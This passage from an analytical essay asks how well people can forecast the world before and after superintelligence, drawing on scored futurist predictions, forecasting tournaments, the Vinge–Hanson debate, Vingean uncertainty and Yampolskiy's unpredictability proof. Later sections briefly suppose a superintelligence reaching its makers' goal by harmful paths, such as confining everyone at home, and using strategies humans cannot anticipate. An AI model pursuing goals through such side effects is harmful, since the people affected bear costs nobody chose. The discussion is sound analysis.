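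Popper did not think he had ruled out every prediction about society. He wrote that his argument excludes predicting historical developments only so far as the growth of knowledge may influence them. He considered the argument compatible with testing a social theory, such as one in economics, through conditional forecasts, which predict that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. So even if we accept the whole argument, it affects only P(*r*), the chance that the world takes a given route, and not P(*O* | *r*), the chance of an outcome given that route.

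A defender of Popper can still reply that the television forecasters predicted only the easy part. We could know that somebody will build a machine more intelligent than any human without knowing whether its owners can copy it cheaply or how many other groups could build one, and the outcome may depend heavily on both. The reply supports a weaker version of Popper's conclusion: people can often foresee what an invention will do but have much more trouble foreseeing how it will work, and some of the consequences depend on how it works.

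MacIntyre also described sources of unpredictability that don't involve new concepts. People cannot predict their own decisions before they make them. Rivals have reasons to hide their plans and mislead each other, and trivial accidents sometimes have large effects. All three apply to institutions at least as much as to inventions. A forecaster with a complete list of the next fifty years' inventions would still have to predict which governments will ban or fund them.

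### Clarke's crewed relay stations

Clarke (1945) correctly predicted the communications satellite but was wrong about its machinery. His *Wireless World* article, *Extra-Terrestrial Relays*, addressed the limited range of television. A station could serve an area only about a hundred miles across, so covering even a small country would require relays every fifty miles or less, and engineers had no way to send television across an ocean.

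Clarke, who later became famous for his science fiction, pointed out that a satellite orbiting above the equator, 42,000 km from the centre of the Earth, would take 24 hours to go round and so stay over the same spot. Three such satellites, evenly spaced and linked by radio or light beams, could serve the whole globe. He calculated that each would need about 1.2 kilowatts to broadcast to everything below it, less than half the average power of London's television service, which covered a radius of under fifty miles.

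Clarke was right about all of this. Lakdiva's *The 1945 Proposal by Arthur C. Clarke for Geostationary Satellite Communications* dates the launch of Early Bird, the first commercial geostationary communications satellite, to 6 April 1965, and counts over 500 active satellites in the same orbit in 2021. In a later essay for American Heritage, Clarke dated the first use of the general idea to a broadcast by President Eisenhower in December 1958.

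But Early Bird, which had solar cells and no crew, was very different from what Clarke had pictured. He imagined that rockets would carry up material for a large space station with living quarters and laboratories, and that a regular rocket service would bring supplies and relieve the crew. He suggested powering the transmitters with a steam engine, using mirrors to concentrate sunlight on its boiler, though he added that photoelectric devices might use the sunlight more directly.

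Clarke made this mistake even though the same article contained the idea he needed. It predicts that within a few years people would steer radio-controlled rockets into orbit and leave them there to broadcast scientific information. If he had put his relay equipment on one of those rockets, he would have described the modern communications satellite. The article does not mention the usual explanation for the crew, which is that the vacuum tubes of the time burned out and needed replacing. A private paper that Clarke circulated a few months earlier, quoted in *May 25, 1945*, suggests another explanation. It introduces the space station as a refuelling depot for ships leaving the Earth, then presents worldwide radio as a job for which the station is ideally suited. Clarke seems to have started with a station that spaceflight enthusiasts already wanted and found a use for it. If so, his mistake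 was to keep a familiar idea, and he could have avoided it without knowing anything about the future.

He also misjudged the surrounding technology. He thought atomic-powered rockets were probably less than twenty years away, and he concluded that long-distance relay chains on the ground were hardly worth much effort. Twenty years later, Early Bird went up on a chemical rocket. Today, undersea cables carry most communications between continents.

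Whether a relay has a crew makes no difference to television viewers, but it greatly affects who can own one. In the 1960s only the United States and the Soviet Union could put people into orbit, and neither had anything like a regular service to 42,000 km. If relays had needed crews, those two governments might have controlled worldwide broadcasting for decades. Because an uncrewed satellite needs only one launch, companies and much smaller countries could have their own. A reader in 1945 who tried to work out the politics of satellite television from Clarke's article would probably have gone wrong, even though Clarke had described the service correctly.

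### How old forecasts have scored

Clarke's article is famous because its prediction came true, so it doesn't show how often such predictions do. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) complains that most arguments about long-range forecasting consist of a few hand-picked successes or failures. He looked for systematic assessments of forecasts made at least ten years ahead for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and commissioned one himself, but found it difficult to learn much from any of them.

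He gives seven reasons. Many forecasts are too vague to judge, and the data needed to check a precise one may not exist. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and it is unclear whether they had much incentive to be right. There is usually no simple method to compare the forecasts with, so we can't tell whether the predictions were hard to make. Few studies can show what made some forecasters more accurate than others. Finally, old forecasting exercises may be too different from the forecasts we want to make now.

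Vague wording often makes it hard to tell whether a forecast came true. In 1964, forecasters predicted that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser points out that the internet meets this description in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Another 1964 forecast was that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and he asks whether a machine that only beats people at chess would count. By contrast, the 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is easy to check. The true figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was about 4% too high.

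Governments were already counting population in 1980. Forecasters can be precise about such things because they have a definition and a trend to start from, but they have neither for an invention nobody has made. The forecasts we can score most clearly therefore tend to be the ones least affected by Popper's argument, so a good record on them is weak evidence that forecasters can predict new technology.

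A 2022 project tried to avoid this problem by scoring predictions about technology in bulk. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Holden Karnofsky explains that he asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. He picked them because they were famous for their fiction rather than for being right. Arb collected 475 files containing about a third of their non-fiction, extracted every prediction it could find, and marked each as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. The main results cover predictions for at least thirty years ahead, although most had no clear date and Arb filled one in from the same author's other predictions.

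Leaving out the ambiguous cases, Asimov was right 44% of the time, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%. Arb also separated predictions about what technology would be able to do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Karnofsky gives the totals and the figures for technology alone, and subtracting one from the other gives the rest:

| Writer | Technology alone: right, wrong | Share right | Economy and culture: right, wrong | Share right |
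|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11, 4 | 73% | 12, 25 | 32% |
| Clarke | 85, 82 | 51% | 44, 66 | 40% |
| Heinlein | 14, 20 | 41% | 5, 21 | 19% |
| All three | 110, 106 | 51% | 61, 112 | 35% |

Each of the three writers was less accurate when the predictions involved society. The comparison is rough, because those predictions may have been harder and most of the data come from Clarke.

The forecasts missed in several ways. Asimov was wrong about the device when he wrote in 1964 that by 2014 even ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the surface. Clarke was largely wrong about the date when he wrote in 1949 that there would be robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983, since robots did eventually explore parts of Mars. In 1960 he imagined factories that would use cheap thermonuclear power to extract metals from the sea, perhaps before the end of the century, but that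 power source hadn't arrived by then. Asimov correctly said that by 2014 only uncrewed ships would have landed on Mars and that people would use the screens of their phones to read documents. Clarke also correctly predicted in 1964 that people would be able to contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where those friends were.

Karnofsky called this record "fine". He thought Asimov looked impressive, Heinlein looked bad, and Clarke was in between. He admitted there is no clear benchmark for how many predictions someone should get right, so his verdict depends on how difficult the predictions look in hindsight.

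The score also depends on how strictly the predictions are marked. If we count ambiguous cases and near misses as wrong, the three writers' combined score falls from 44% to 37%. Arb marked as right at least one statement that something "may well" happen, which could hardly have turned out wrong. Graders have given the inventor Ray Kurzweil very different scores. Karnofsky cites two projects that scored predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. In the first, about as many of the predictions for 2009 were at least weakly true as were at least weakly false. In the second, the false predictions for 2019 outnumbered the true ones by almost three to one. On a strict reading of a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions, 4 of 59 (7%) came true as written, while his supporters have claimed 86%.

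Other professional futurists also do poorly when their predictions are read strictly. About 10% of the predictions in Patrick Dixon's *Futurewise* (1998) came true, and about 3% of those in the first part of Michio Kaku's *Visions* (1997). Dixon was roughly right that phone lines would get cheaper but wrong about how people would respond. He predicted that homes would have a large number of lines by 2005, but people bought mobile phones instead. He made this mistake even though he expected mobile phones to catch on sooner than they did.

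People who know a subject in detail may do better. In 2004 the programmer Steve Yegge made nine predictions about software, mostly for the next five to ten years, and about half came true on a similarly strict reading. But his predictions covered a shorter period, and people tend to remember forecasters like him because they did well.

Karnofsky sees a recurring pattern in which people get 40–50% of their interesting predictions right but present them with far too much confidence. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000*, a well-known work of professional futurism, fits this pattern. A later assessment judged about 45% of its forecasts accurate, while Muehlhauser interpreted Kahn and Wiener as 90–95% confident. Karnofsky thinks a hit rate like this is good enough to take forecasts about advanced AI seriously, especially since recent forecasters have put in much more work.

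That may be right for a single prediction, such as whether transformative AI will arrive this century, but it is less reassuring for someone trying to describe the whole world into which superintelligence arrives. If such a description has five independent parts, each with a 45% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.45⁵, or about 2%. In reality the parts are linked, which would usually raise that chance, but a forecaster who needs all five should still expect to get at least one wrong.

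### Forecasts with probabilities attached

Scoring is easier when forecasters answer precise questions and give probabilities. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that people made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and back the claim with at least one test explosion. The 1997 group also considered 40 possible secessions and border changes. The researchers chose subjects that change slowly to give forecasters what they call a sporting chance.

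They used the Brier score, which for a single forecast is

$$(f - x)^2$$

where *f* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and somebody who always says 50% gets 0.25.

On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and the other forecasters 0.057. Someone who knew the overall frequency of such events in advance and always gave it as the answer would have scored about 0.08. On borders, specialists averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that was not statistically significant, and always giving the overall frequency would have scored about 0.13. On both subjects, errors grew the further ahead people forecast, but they grew 2.5 times as fast for borders.

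Some people predicted some political facts up to 25 years ahead with real skill. This counts against the view that long-range forecasting is hopeless, which Tetlock's earlier work had often encouraged. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators by Tetlock and his co-authors, argues that the study undercuts the common belief that specialists in world politics can barely beat well-informed generalists. The results for nuclear weapons do undercut that belief, based on 15 specialists across the two years. But being a specialist made no difference in predicting borders, which are closer to what a forecaster of institutions needs.

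The study also has serious limits, most of which Tetlock and colleagues list. The samples were small and the forecasters worked quickly. The answer scale went up in steps of ten percentage points, so forecasters had to round small risks, and 65% of answers were zero. The results are also sensitive to events that nearly happened. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, and it would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

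A more important limit for this topic is that the forecasters never had to think of possibilities that weren't on a list. The researchers gave them a list of countries that included India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three that declared themselves nuclear powers in the period. Everybody knew what a nuclear weapon was and roughly what a country had to do to get one. The task was like estimating the probabilities of listed routes to superintelligence when there are no unlisted routes.

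Tetlock and colleagues also discuss a mistake that does affect unlisted routes. If an event has the same independent probability *f* every year, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is

$$1 - (1 - f)^T$$

People tend to underestimate how fast small annual chances add up. A 1% annual chance becomes 63% over a century. If, for illustration, there were a 2% chance each year that somebody makes a discovery that opens a new route to superintelligence, the chance of this happening within 25 years would be about 40%.

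The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, has run a larger exercise that covers AI directly. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part between June and October 2022. Some were experts on particular threats to humanity, and others were "superforecasters", people with proven records of accurate prediction. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025. The institute discusses the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

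Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the average probability each group had given to the actual results on three language-model tests (competition mathematics, exam questions from many subjects, and reading comprehension) and to an AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
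| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The participants knew what a gold medal in mathematics was and had no trouble imagining an AI winning one. But when forecasting the date, they put nearly all of their probability on it taking longer than it did.

The same people made the opposite mistake about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but the real cost was $7.50. They expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture between 0.3 and 0.6 million tonnes that year, but the total was 0.01 million tonnes, so the forecasts were at least thirty times too high. Because the errors went in opposite directions, no simple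 correction, such as assuming that everything will take twice as long as people expect, can fix them.

A forecaster who misjudges the arrival dates of two technologies in opposite directions can also get their order wrong. Suppose the forecaster expects one technology in ten years and a second in twenty. If the first takes twice as long as expected and the second half as long, the second arrives ten years before the first. When the order affects what happens next, as it might with superintelligence and molecular manufacturing, the forecaster is wrong about the starting conditions as well as the dates.

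The institute found little difference in overall accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but individual forecasters did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or assuming that the current trend would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't occur. People interested in superintelligence are looking for cases where the no-change rule fails, such as the AI tests, on which a forecaster following that rule would have expected no progress.

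The institute found almost no correlation between how well people did on the tournament's 38 short-range questions and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100, so we can't use their short-range accuracy in this tournament to decide whose long-range views to trust.

### What could people have foreseen before farming or printing?

All these studies cover a few decades at most, and they mainly concern whether something will exist or how much of it there will be. The largest effects of a technology may come much later. Bostrom (2007), in *Technological revolutions*, says that two of the main difficulties in judging a new technology are that its long-term impacts are unpredictable and that technological revolutions change culture and perhaps human nature, as well as material conditions. In an earlier précis, *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* (2006), he suggested considering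 how well our methods of assessing new technology would have worked in past technological revolutions.

Farming began about eleven thousand years ago. Bostrom notes that population exploded while nutrition and quality of life declined, at least at first. Much later, the denser populations led to far faster cultural and technological development. A forager who watched the first fields might have predicted that planting would feed more people from the same land, and might even have noticed that the farmers ate worse. She probably could not have predicted written law or standing armies, which depended on further inventions and on decisions by people living thousands of years after her.

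Printing is closer to our situation, because fifteenth-century Europeans already had books, universities and the Church. Anyone who saw Gutenberg's press could have predicted cheaper Bibles. Bostrom credits the press with helping to bring about the Reformation, the scientific revolution and mass literacy, and adds that an improved version later printed *Mein Kampf*. Cheaper Bibles followed almost directly from what the machine did, but the other effects depended on what people chose to write and how readers reacted. Printing also made knowledge grow faster, so many of its effects came through a process that Popper thought nobody could predict.

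These examples are a thought experiment and don't measure how well people forecast. Nobody wrote down forecasts about farming when it began, and Bostrom chose technologies that we remember because they changed so much. A list of ordinary inventions would include many whose effects people foresaw well enough. But farming and printing are probably the better comparison, because if superintelligence resembles any past inventions, it would be those.

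Bostrom thought the exercise might make us more modest about long-term predictions and more alert to effects that assessments tend to miss, such as changes in culture, the balance of power and what people want. Perhaps most importantly, it might draw attention to the further technologies that one technology makes possible. This matters for the world before superintelligence as well as after it, because the laws, companies and habits that exist when superintelligence arrives will partly be effects of technologies that spread between now and then. Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein did worst at predicting effects of this kind.

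## Predicting a mind more capable than one's own

Suppose a forecaster knew everything about the world in which superintelligence will arrive, including the technology, the laws and the people who will build the first superintelligent mind. She would still have to predict what that mind will do. Vinge thought people could not do this, and he usually explained why with the example of a goldfish.

### Mark Twain and the goldfish

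More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* quotes a 1997 interview in which Vinge said that somebody who brought Mark Twain to 1997 in a time machine could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, but that a goldfish given the same explanation would remain "permanently clueless". Vinge thought that people, like Twain, could understand the technical progress made so far if it were explained to them, but that they would be as unable as the goldfish to understand progress after the singularity.

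Vinge's comparison of Twain with a goldfish is about whether each could understand the future if someone explained it. Twain would have understood a description of 1997, but he could not have predicted it. So even if Vinge was wrong and we are more like Twain than the goldfish, we may still be unable to forecast what a superintelligence will do.

Hanson's 1998 comment rejected the idea that a superintelligence would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought, not because we are so far above them. A mind that can think abstractly and knows a good deal about minds in general should be able to grasp the general nature of a much more capable one. Humanity can also handle more complexity than any individual, since groups already manage systems that no member fully understands.

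He had made the case more fully that July in *Incomprehensible Minds*, a message to the Extropians list (Hanson, 1998). He wrote that the sciences of mind give us enough concepts to imagine a "zoo of possible minds" and to work out when people would want to build each kind. We couldn't trace all the ways these minds might interact, so our foresight would fade as the possibilities multiplied, which is what usually happens. Believing in an incomprehensible superintelligence requires the stronger claim that the world would start producing creatures we cannot imagine long before it had produced most of the ones we can, and that the unimaginable ones would be the important ones.

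Hanson admitted that he was swayed by the apparent generality of human language and computation, and he thought that enough people with enough time could understand almost anything important. That may be true, but a forecaster has to understand a development before it happens.

Damien Sullivan, another of the 1998 commentators, made a similar argument from the theory of computation. Alan Turing had shown that a single machine, with the right instructions and enough memory, can carry out any step-by-step computation that any other such machine can. A person with a pencil and enough paper can do the same, so Sullivan wrote, "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer." People who expect human-level AI rely on this equivalence, and he found it slightly incoherent for them to expect the AI to become something humans are intrinsically unable to understand. His argument seems too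 quick, because someone could carry out every step by hand without knowing what the whole calculation was about.

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, raised a different objection, that two machines can compute the same things but need very different resources to do it. An ordinary computer would generally have to store 2³⁰⁰ numbers, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, to describe 300 quantum bits in full, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. If quantum computers can solve problems of this kind, no brain could reproduce their work. Nielsen called the case for this plausible but not watertight.

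The objection works without quantum computers too. A person working by hand at one step per second would need more than thirty million years to follow one second of work by a machine running at 10¹⁵ steps per second. Sullivan accepted that a detailed understanding might be out of date by the time it arrived, but he did not think this was the issue, since people in 1798 couldn't predict 1898 either. He took Vinge's worry to be that we would be unable to imagine the possibilities at all. Sullivan thought we could imagine a great many and might come close to what actually happens, without knowing beforehand which guess was the close one. That answers the worry Vinge had as a novelist, but it doesn't help much with forecasting.

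In a message that Finney and colleagues preserve, Hal Finney came closer to the forecaster's problem by asking how well an insect's model of the world predicts human behaviour, at the level of detail the insect needs. Butterflies avoid large animals, and this counts as a successful prediction because some people do try to catch butterflies. Lice and cockroaches have thrived among humans without understanding human society. Finney concluded that we might predict some simple things about superhuman minds without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

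This reply usefully separates prediction from understanding, but lice and cockroaches are among the insects that did well. A species that died out when farmers drained its marsh also had instincts that worked until then, and none of them concerned drainage. An insect's instincts fit the human actions its ancestors lived through, and nobody has lived through the arrival of a superintelligence.

### What Vinge conceded

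Vinge conceded that he had no decisive argument against Hanson, and he also described superhuman minds in a way that made them seem less alien. He wrote that over the previous five or ten years he had found it increasingly plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no greater than a human intellect. Much of our own thinking is unconscious, perhaps including our creativity. A superhuman might resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition, whose fairly ordinary conscious mind makes decisions using the results of an enormous amount of unconscious processing.

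Such a mind would be easier to imagine than a god but not much easier to predict, because its decisions would still depend on hidden processing that we couldn't follow.

In a message of 7 September in *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) wrote that Vinge had mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, though Vinge still liked the word for some reason. Hanson in turn granted that later technology might make radically different styles of cognition possible. The two then had little to disagree about on this point, and Hanson moved on to how fast the change would come.

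The agreement didn't last. Twelve days later, Vinge told the list that the change would very likely be as great as the difference between a human and a chimpanzee or a goldfish. He used the goldfish again in a 2008 interview, which Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024) after Vinge's death. In *A Chat with Vernor Vinge* (2011), he told Ottinger that the consequences of superhuman intelligence were "essentially unknowable".

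In 2008 Vinge added the important qualification that the question may be moot if people become smarter along the way. He recalled that the roboticist Hans Moravec had told him in 1982 that he intended to "ride that curve" and expected to understand quite clearly what was going on. Whether anyone can do this depends on the route to superintelligence. Intelligence amplification would carry at least some people along, but a program that went from human level to far beyond it in about a hundred hours, a possibility Vinge found very scary, would leave them behind. In an interview with Marshall in *time will tell*, Vinge said that the different routes might also result in "very different styles of thought". None of this helps people forecasting today, because their intelligence has not been amplified.

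Despite his pessimism, Vinge had once suggested that after the singularity, any goal a human could state would be attainable, so long as people could objectively measure success. He accepted that Nielsen had found some exceptions, since physics rules out certain clearly stated goals. Even with these exceptions, this is a strong forecast about results, and Vinge could make it without knowing how superhumans would achieve them.

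### Knowing the result without knowing the moves

Writers on AI alignment later named this combination of ignorance and confidence after Vinge. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the alignment website Arbital, defines it as the state we enter when considering a sufficiently intelligent program. We become less confident about the program's exact actions and more confident about their final outcome.

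The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997. Its programmers could not have predicted every move it would make, because they could then have played as well as Deep Blue by making those moves themselves, and they were not that good at chess. But they knew it would choose moves that led towards winning, because they had written the program that chose them. They could therefore predict the outcome of a game better than the individual moves.

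Chess also allows us to put a number on the confidence. Chess federations rate players with a system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal players each expect 0.50. A lead of 200 points gives the stronger player 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. With a lead of 800 points, the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99.

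A club chess player facing an opponent rated 800 points higher can be almost certain that she will lose. But even if she could guess each of her opponent's moves correctly half the time, her chance of guessing every move in a forty-move game would be 0.5⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, assuming the guesses are independent.

You can expect a stronger chess player to beat you without being able to predict their moves. Arbital explains this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. If there are twenty and you have no idea which it will choose, you can give each of them 5%. RandomBlue then picks its move at random, using your probabilities. In any given position, you have the same expectations about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a decent chance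 against RandomBlue.

The difference is clearest when a move surprises you. If RandomBlue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move is probably bad, and you expect to win sooner. If Deep Blue makes the same move, you should expect to do worse than you had thought. Deep Blue's search rated the move above every alternative, including the one you considered best, so the move is probably better than you realised. You can hold both sets of beliefs at once only because you can't calculate where every line of play leads.

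This kind of uncertainty disappears in very simple games. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could not play it better than a careful child. A person could predict its moves, except when several squares were equally good.

### What Yampolskiy proved

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned the first half of the Deep Blue argument into a formal claim about superintelligence. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, set out to prove that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions that a smarter-than-human system will take to achieve its objectives, even if they know what its final goals are. He argues by contradiction:

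1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. Someone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.
5. This is a contradiction, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The argument that someone who can make the same decisions must be equally smart works only if the person can predict all of the decisions. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can predict a grandmaster's move when only one legal move gets out of check, but that doesn't make them a grandmaster. The proof therefore shows that any human forecaster will get at least some of a superintelligence's decisions wrong, but not how many. A forecaster could be right about 95% of them without contradicting the proof.

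Predicting a machine's decisions shows that a person is as smart as the machine only if the person does it without help and in reasonable time. Someone with a second copy of Deep Blue, running on the same hardware with the same settings, could in principle predict all of its moves and still be a poor chess player. Someone who needed a year to work out what the machine decides in a second would also be right each time, but wouldn't be as smart in any useful sense. Neither exception helps a forecaster much today, because there is no superintelligence to copy or study.

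Yampolskiy acknowledges most of these limits. He writes that his result doesn't rule out better-than-random statistical analysis, and that people can often predict the overall outcome without predicting the steps. Developers of Deep Blue and similar systems could predict only that their programs would try to win, and the programs did win. He also cites Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied physical processes whose details can't be found without running through every step, and found that some of them are predictable when described more coarsely.

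| Kind of prediction | Does the proof rule it out? |
|---|---|
| Every decision, exactly | Yes, for an unaided person |
| One particular decision | No |
| How often it will make a certain kind of decision | No |
| The result its decisions will bring about | No |

Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible, but this doesn't follow from the proof alone. It also requires the premise that a superintelligence will have dangerous actions available to it. A strong chess program is harmless if it can only move pieces on a board, even though nobody can predict its moves. The premise is plausible, but it depends on the world in which people use the superintelligence and what they connect it to.

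### Where the chess case stops helping

Someone describing the world after superintelligence mostly cares about results, so the proof doesn't rule out the most interesting predictions. The chess example suggests that these predictions should become easier as the mind becomes more capable, but a chess forecaster has a lot of information that a forecaster of superintelligence lacks.

Elo ratings come from past games, played under the same rules as the next one. Arbital similarly argues that if a short description covers the results of any agent's past actions, we can infer that the agent was aiming at those results and expect more like them. But a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet has no past actions to describe.

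The formula also assumes that both sides start with the same pieces. A grandmaster who starts without a queen may well lose to a good amateur. For a superintelligence, the pieces are the money, factories, legal rights and other resources that it and its opponents have when it arrives. If one of those opponents is an equally capable superintelligence, the formula gives 0.50, and a forecaster who can't predict the moves can't predict the winner. A forecaster therefore has to know how many superintelligences there will be and how much they differ in ability to be confident about the result.

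In chess, both players know all the rules. Yampolskiy discusses a different situation, which alignment researchers call strong cognitive uncontainability, where an agent uses facts we don't know to form strategies we wouldn't recognise in advance as successful. One argument for expecting this is that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the methods of the twentieth, even though both groups were human. Such surprises need not weaken a forecast that the agent will succeed, but they make it harder to predict what else will happen along the way.

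In chess, a win counts the same whether it takes twenty moves or eighty, but someone forecasting the state of the world also has to predict how a superintelligence will achieve its goal. Yampolskiy notes that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state, and most of them have bad side effects. A superintelligence asked to eliminate an infectious disease might develop a vaccine or keep everybody at home for ten years. Someone who predicted only that the disease would disappear would be correct but would miss most of what happened.

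The biggest difference between chess and this problem is that the rules of chess set the goal, while a superintelligence would get its goal from its makers, either deliberately or by accident. Yampolskiy adds that in most real cases the goal may not be precisely known, or may be as abstract as making the world better. Some intermediate aims, such as acquiring energy, might be useful for almost any goal, but a forecaster who predicted them still wouldn't know what the superintelligence would use the energy for.

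An invented example shows how much this matters. Two groups are competing to build the first superintelligence. One would ask it to flood a valley for a reservoir, and the other would ask it to keep the valley dry. Let *w* be the probability that the group that wants a dry valley gets there first, and *c* the probability that a superintelligence achieves the goal its makers give it. If failure means that the opposite happens, the probability that the valley stays dry is

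$$P(\text{dry}) = wc + (1-w)(1-c)$$

With *w* at 0.5, this comes to 0.50 whatever the value of *c*. A forecaster who is 99% sure that the superintelligence will get its way (*c* = 0.99) knows no more about the valley than one who is 60% sure (*c* = 0.6). Once they find out who built it, the first forecaster's estimate moves from 0.50 to either 0.99 or 0.01, while the second's moves only to 0.60 or 0.40. The more reliably a superintelligence achieves its goals, the more the outcome depends on whose goals they are.

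Vingean uncertainty therefore helps with the conditional forecast, *P*(*O* | *r*), if *r* includes the goal and the circumstances. It doesn't help with *P*(*r*), and it makes the unknown starting point a more important problem.

Bostrom's 1998 comment, which Yampolskiy quotes at length, shows what a forecast would look like if we accepted this. Bostrom suggested listing the values that many of the most influential people might plausibly hold when somebody creates the first superintelligence. Each value has a corresponding end state, the world that contains as much of that value as possible. Under what he called the track hypothesis, once events start heading toward one of these end states, they will continue until they reach it. The list of possible futures might then be fairly short.

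Bostrom saw that this would leave a lot unknown. Even if we knew that the superintelligence would maximise pleasure, we might struggle to work out which arrangement of matter contains the most pleasure, or to imagine what living in it would be like. To say which track is likely, a forecaster would also have to predict what influential people will value at an unknown date, and predictions about society have a worse record than predictions about machines. If the builders make a serious mistake, which Bostrom thought possible, the superintelligence could have values that nobody holds and no forecaster has listed.

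## Predictions that do not depend on the route

A route-independent prediction is about equally likely to be true whichever route the world takes to superintelligence. Anyone who could justify such a prediction would not need to know what technology and society were like beforehand, but the justification has to cover routes that nobody has listed. Outcome *F*, that the world uses more energy ten years after the first superintelligence than before it, still needs such a justification.

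People have used physics, economics and the theory of rational choice to argue for predictions that hold whatever the route to superintelligence. Several of these arguments depend on assumptions about the route. We can find those assumptions by asking whether a prediction holds for trained software, brain emulations and biologically enhanced humans, and whether it holds with one dominant system as well as with many.

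### What no mind can do

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Michael Nielsen argued that prediction doesn't require certainty. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody knew that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information justified a very high probability. By this standard, ruling out some futures counts as prediction, and Nielsen thought that physics and the theory of computation could rule out quite a lot.

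A superintelligence would be made of matter, so it couldn't do anything that is physically impossible for all matter. Special relativity implies that anyone who could send a signal faster than light could also send one into the past. There is no evidence that signals can travel into the past and there are good reasons to think they can't, so a superintelligence very probably couldn't send one faster than light. Physicists can also find new limits without new experiments. In 1982, two groups used only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s to show that no device can copy an unknown quantum state.

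Genewein and colleagues give a longer list of limits, including a minimum energy needed to erase information, a maximum speed of computation, and a maximum amount of information that a finite space with finite energy can hold. They add that building things takes time, and that some experiments have to run in real time because nobody can simulate the weather, living things or whole economies precisely enough.

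Predictions based on physical limits are the clearest example of predictions that do not depend on the route to superintelligence. The limits apply equally to a program, an emulation and an enhanced person, and even a million superintelligences working together couldn't get around them. This assumes only that present physics is right about what is impossible.

However, physical limits still allow a very wide range of outcomes. At room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and today's chips use thousands of times more. Superintelligences could in principle do far more computing than people do now while using less energy, so this limit doesn't settle even *F*.

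Nielsen also used a limit from computer science. The problem known as Succinct Circuit Value is to work out the output of an enormous logic circuit from a short description of it. Computer scientists had proved that no ordinary computer can do this efficiently, because the number of steps needed grows faster than any fixed power of the description's length. Nielsen overstated the result by saying that the proof covered quantum computers too. In 1998 nobody had proved a quantum shortcut impossible, though few people expected one.

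Nielsen complained that almost all the important questions in this field were still open, and gave P versus NP as an example. It asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, and it was still open in early December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding "VP versus VNP" conjecture* (2026). But in November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP differs from VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). This means that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute a quantity called the permanent over ordinary numbers grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size.

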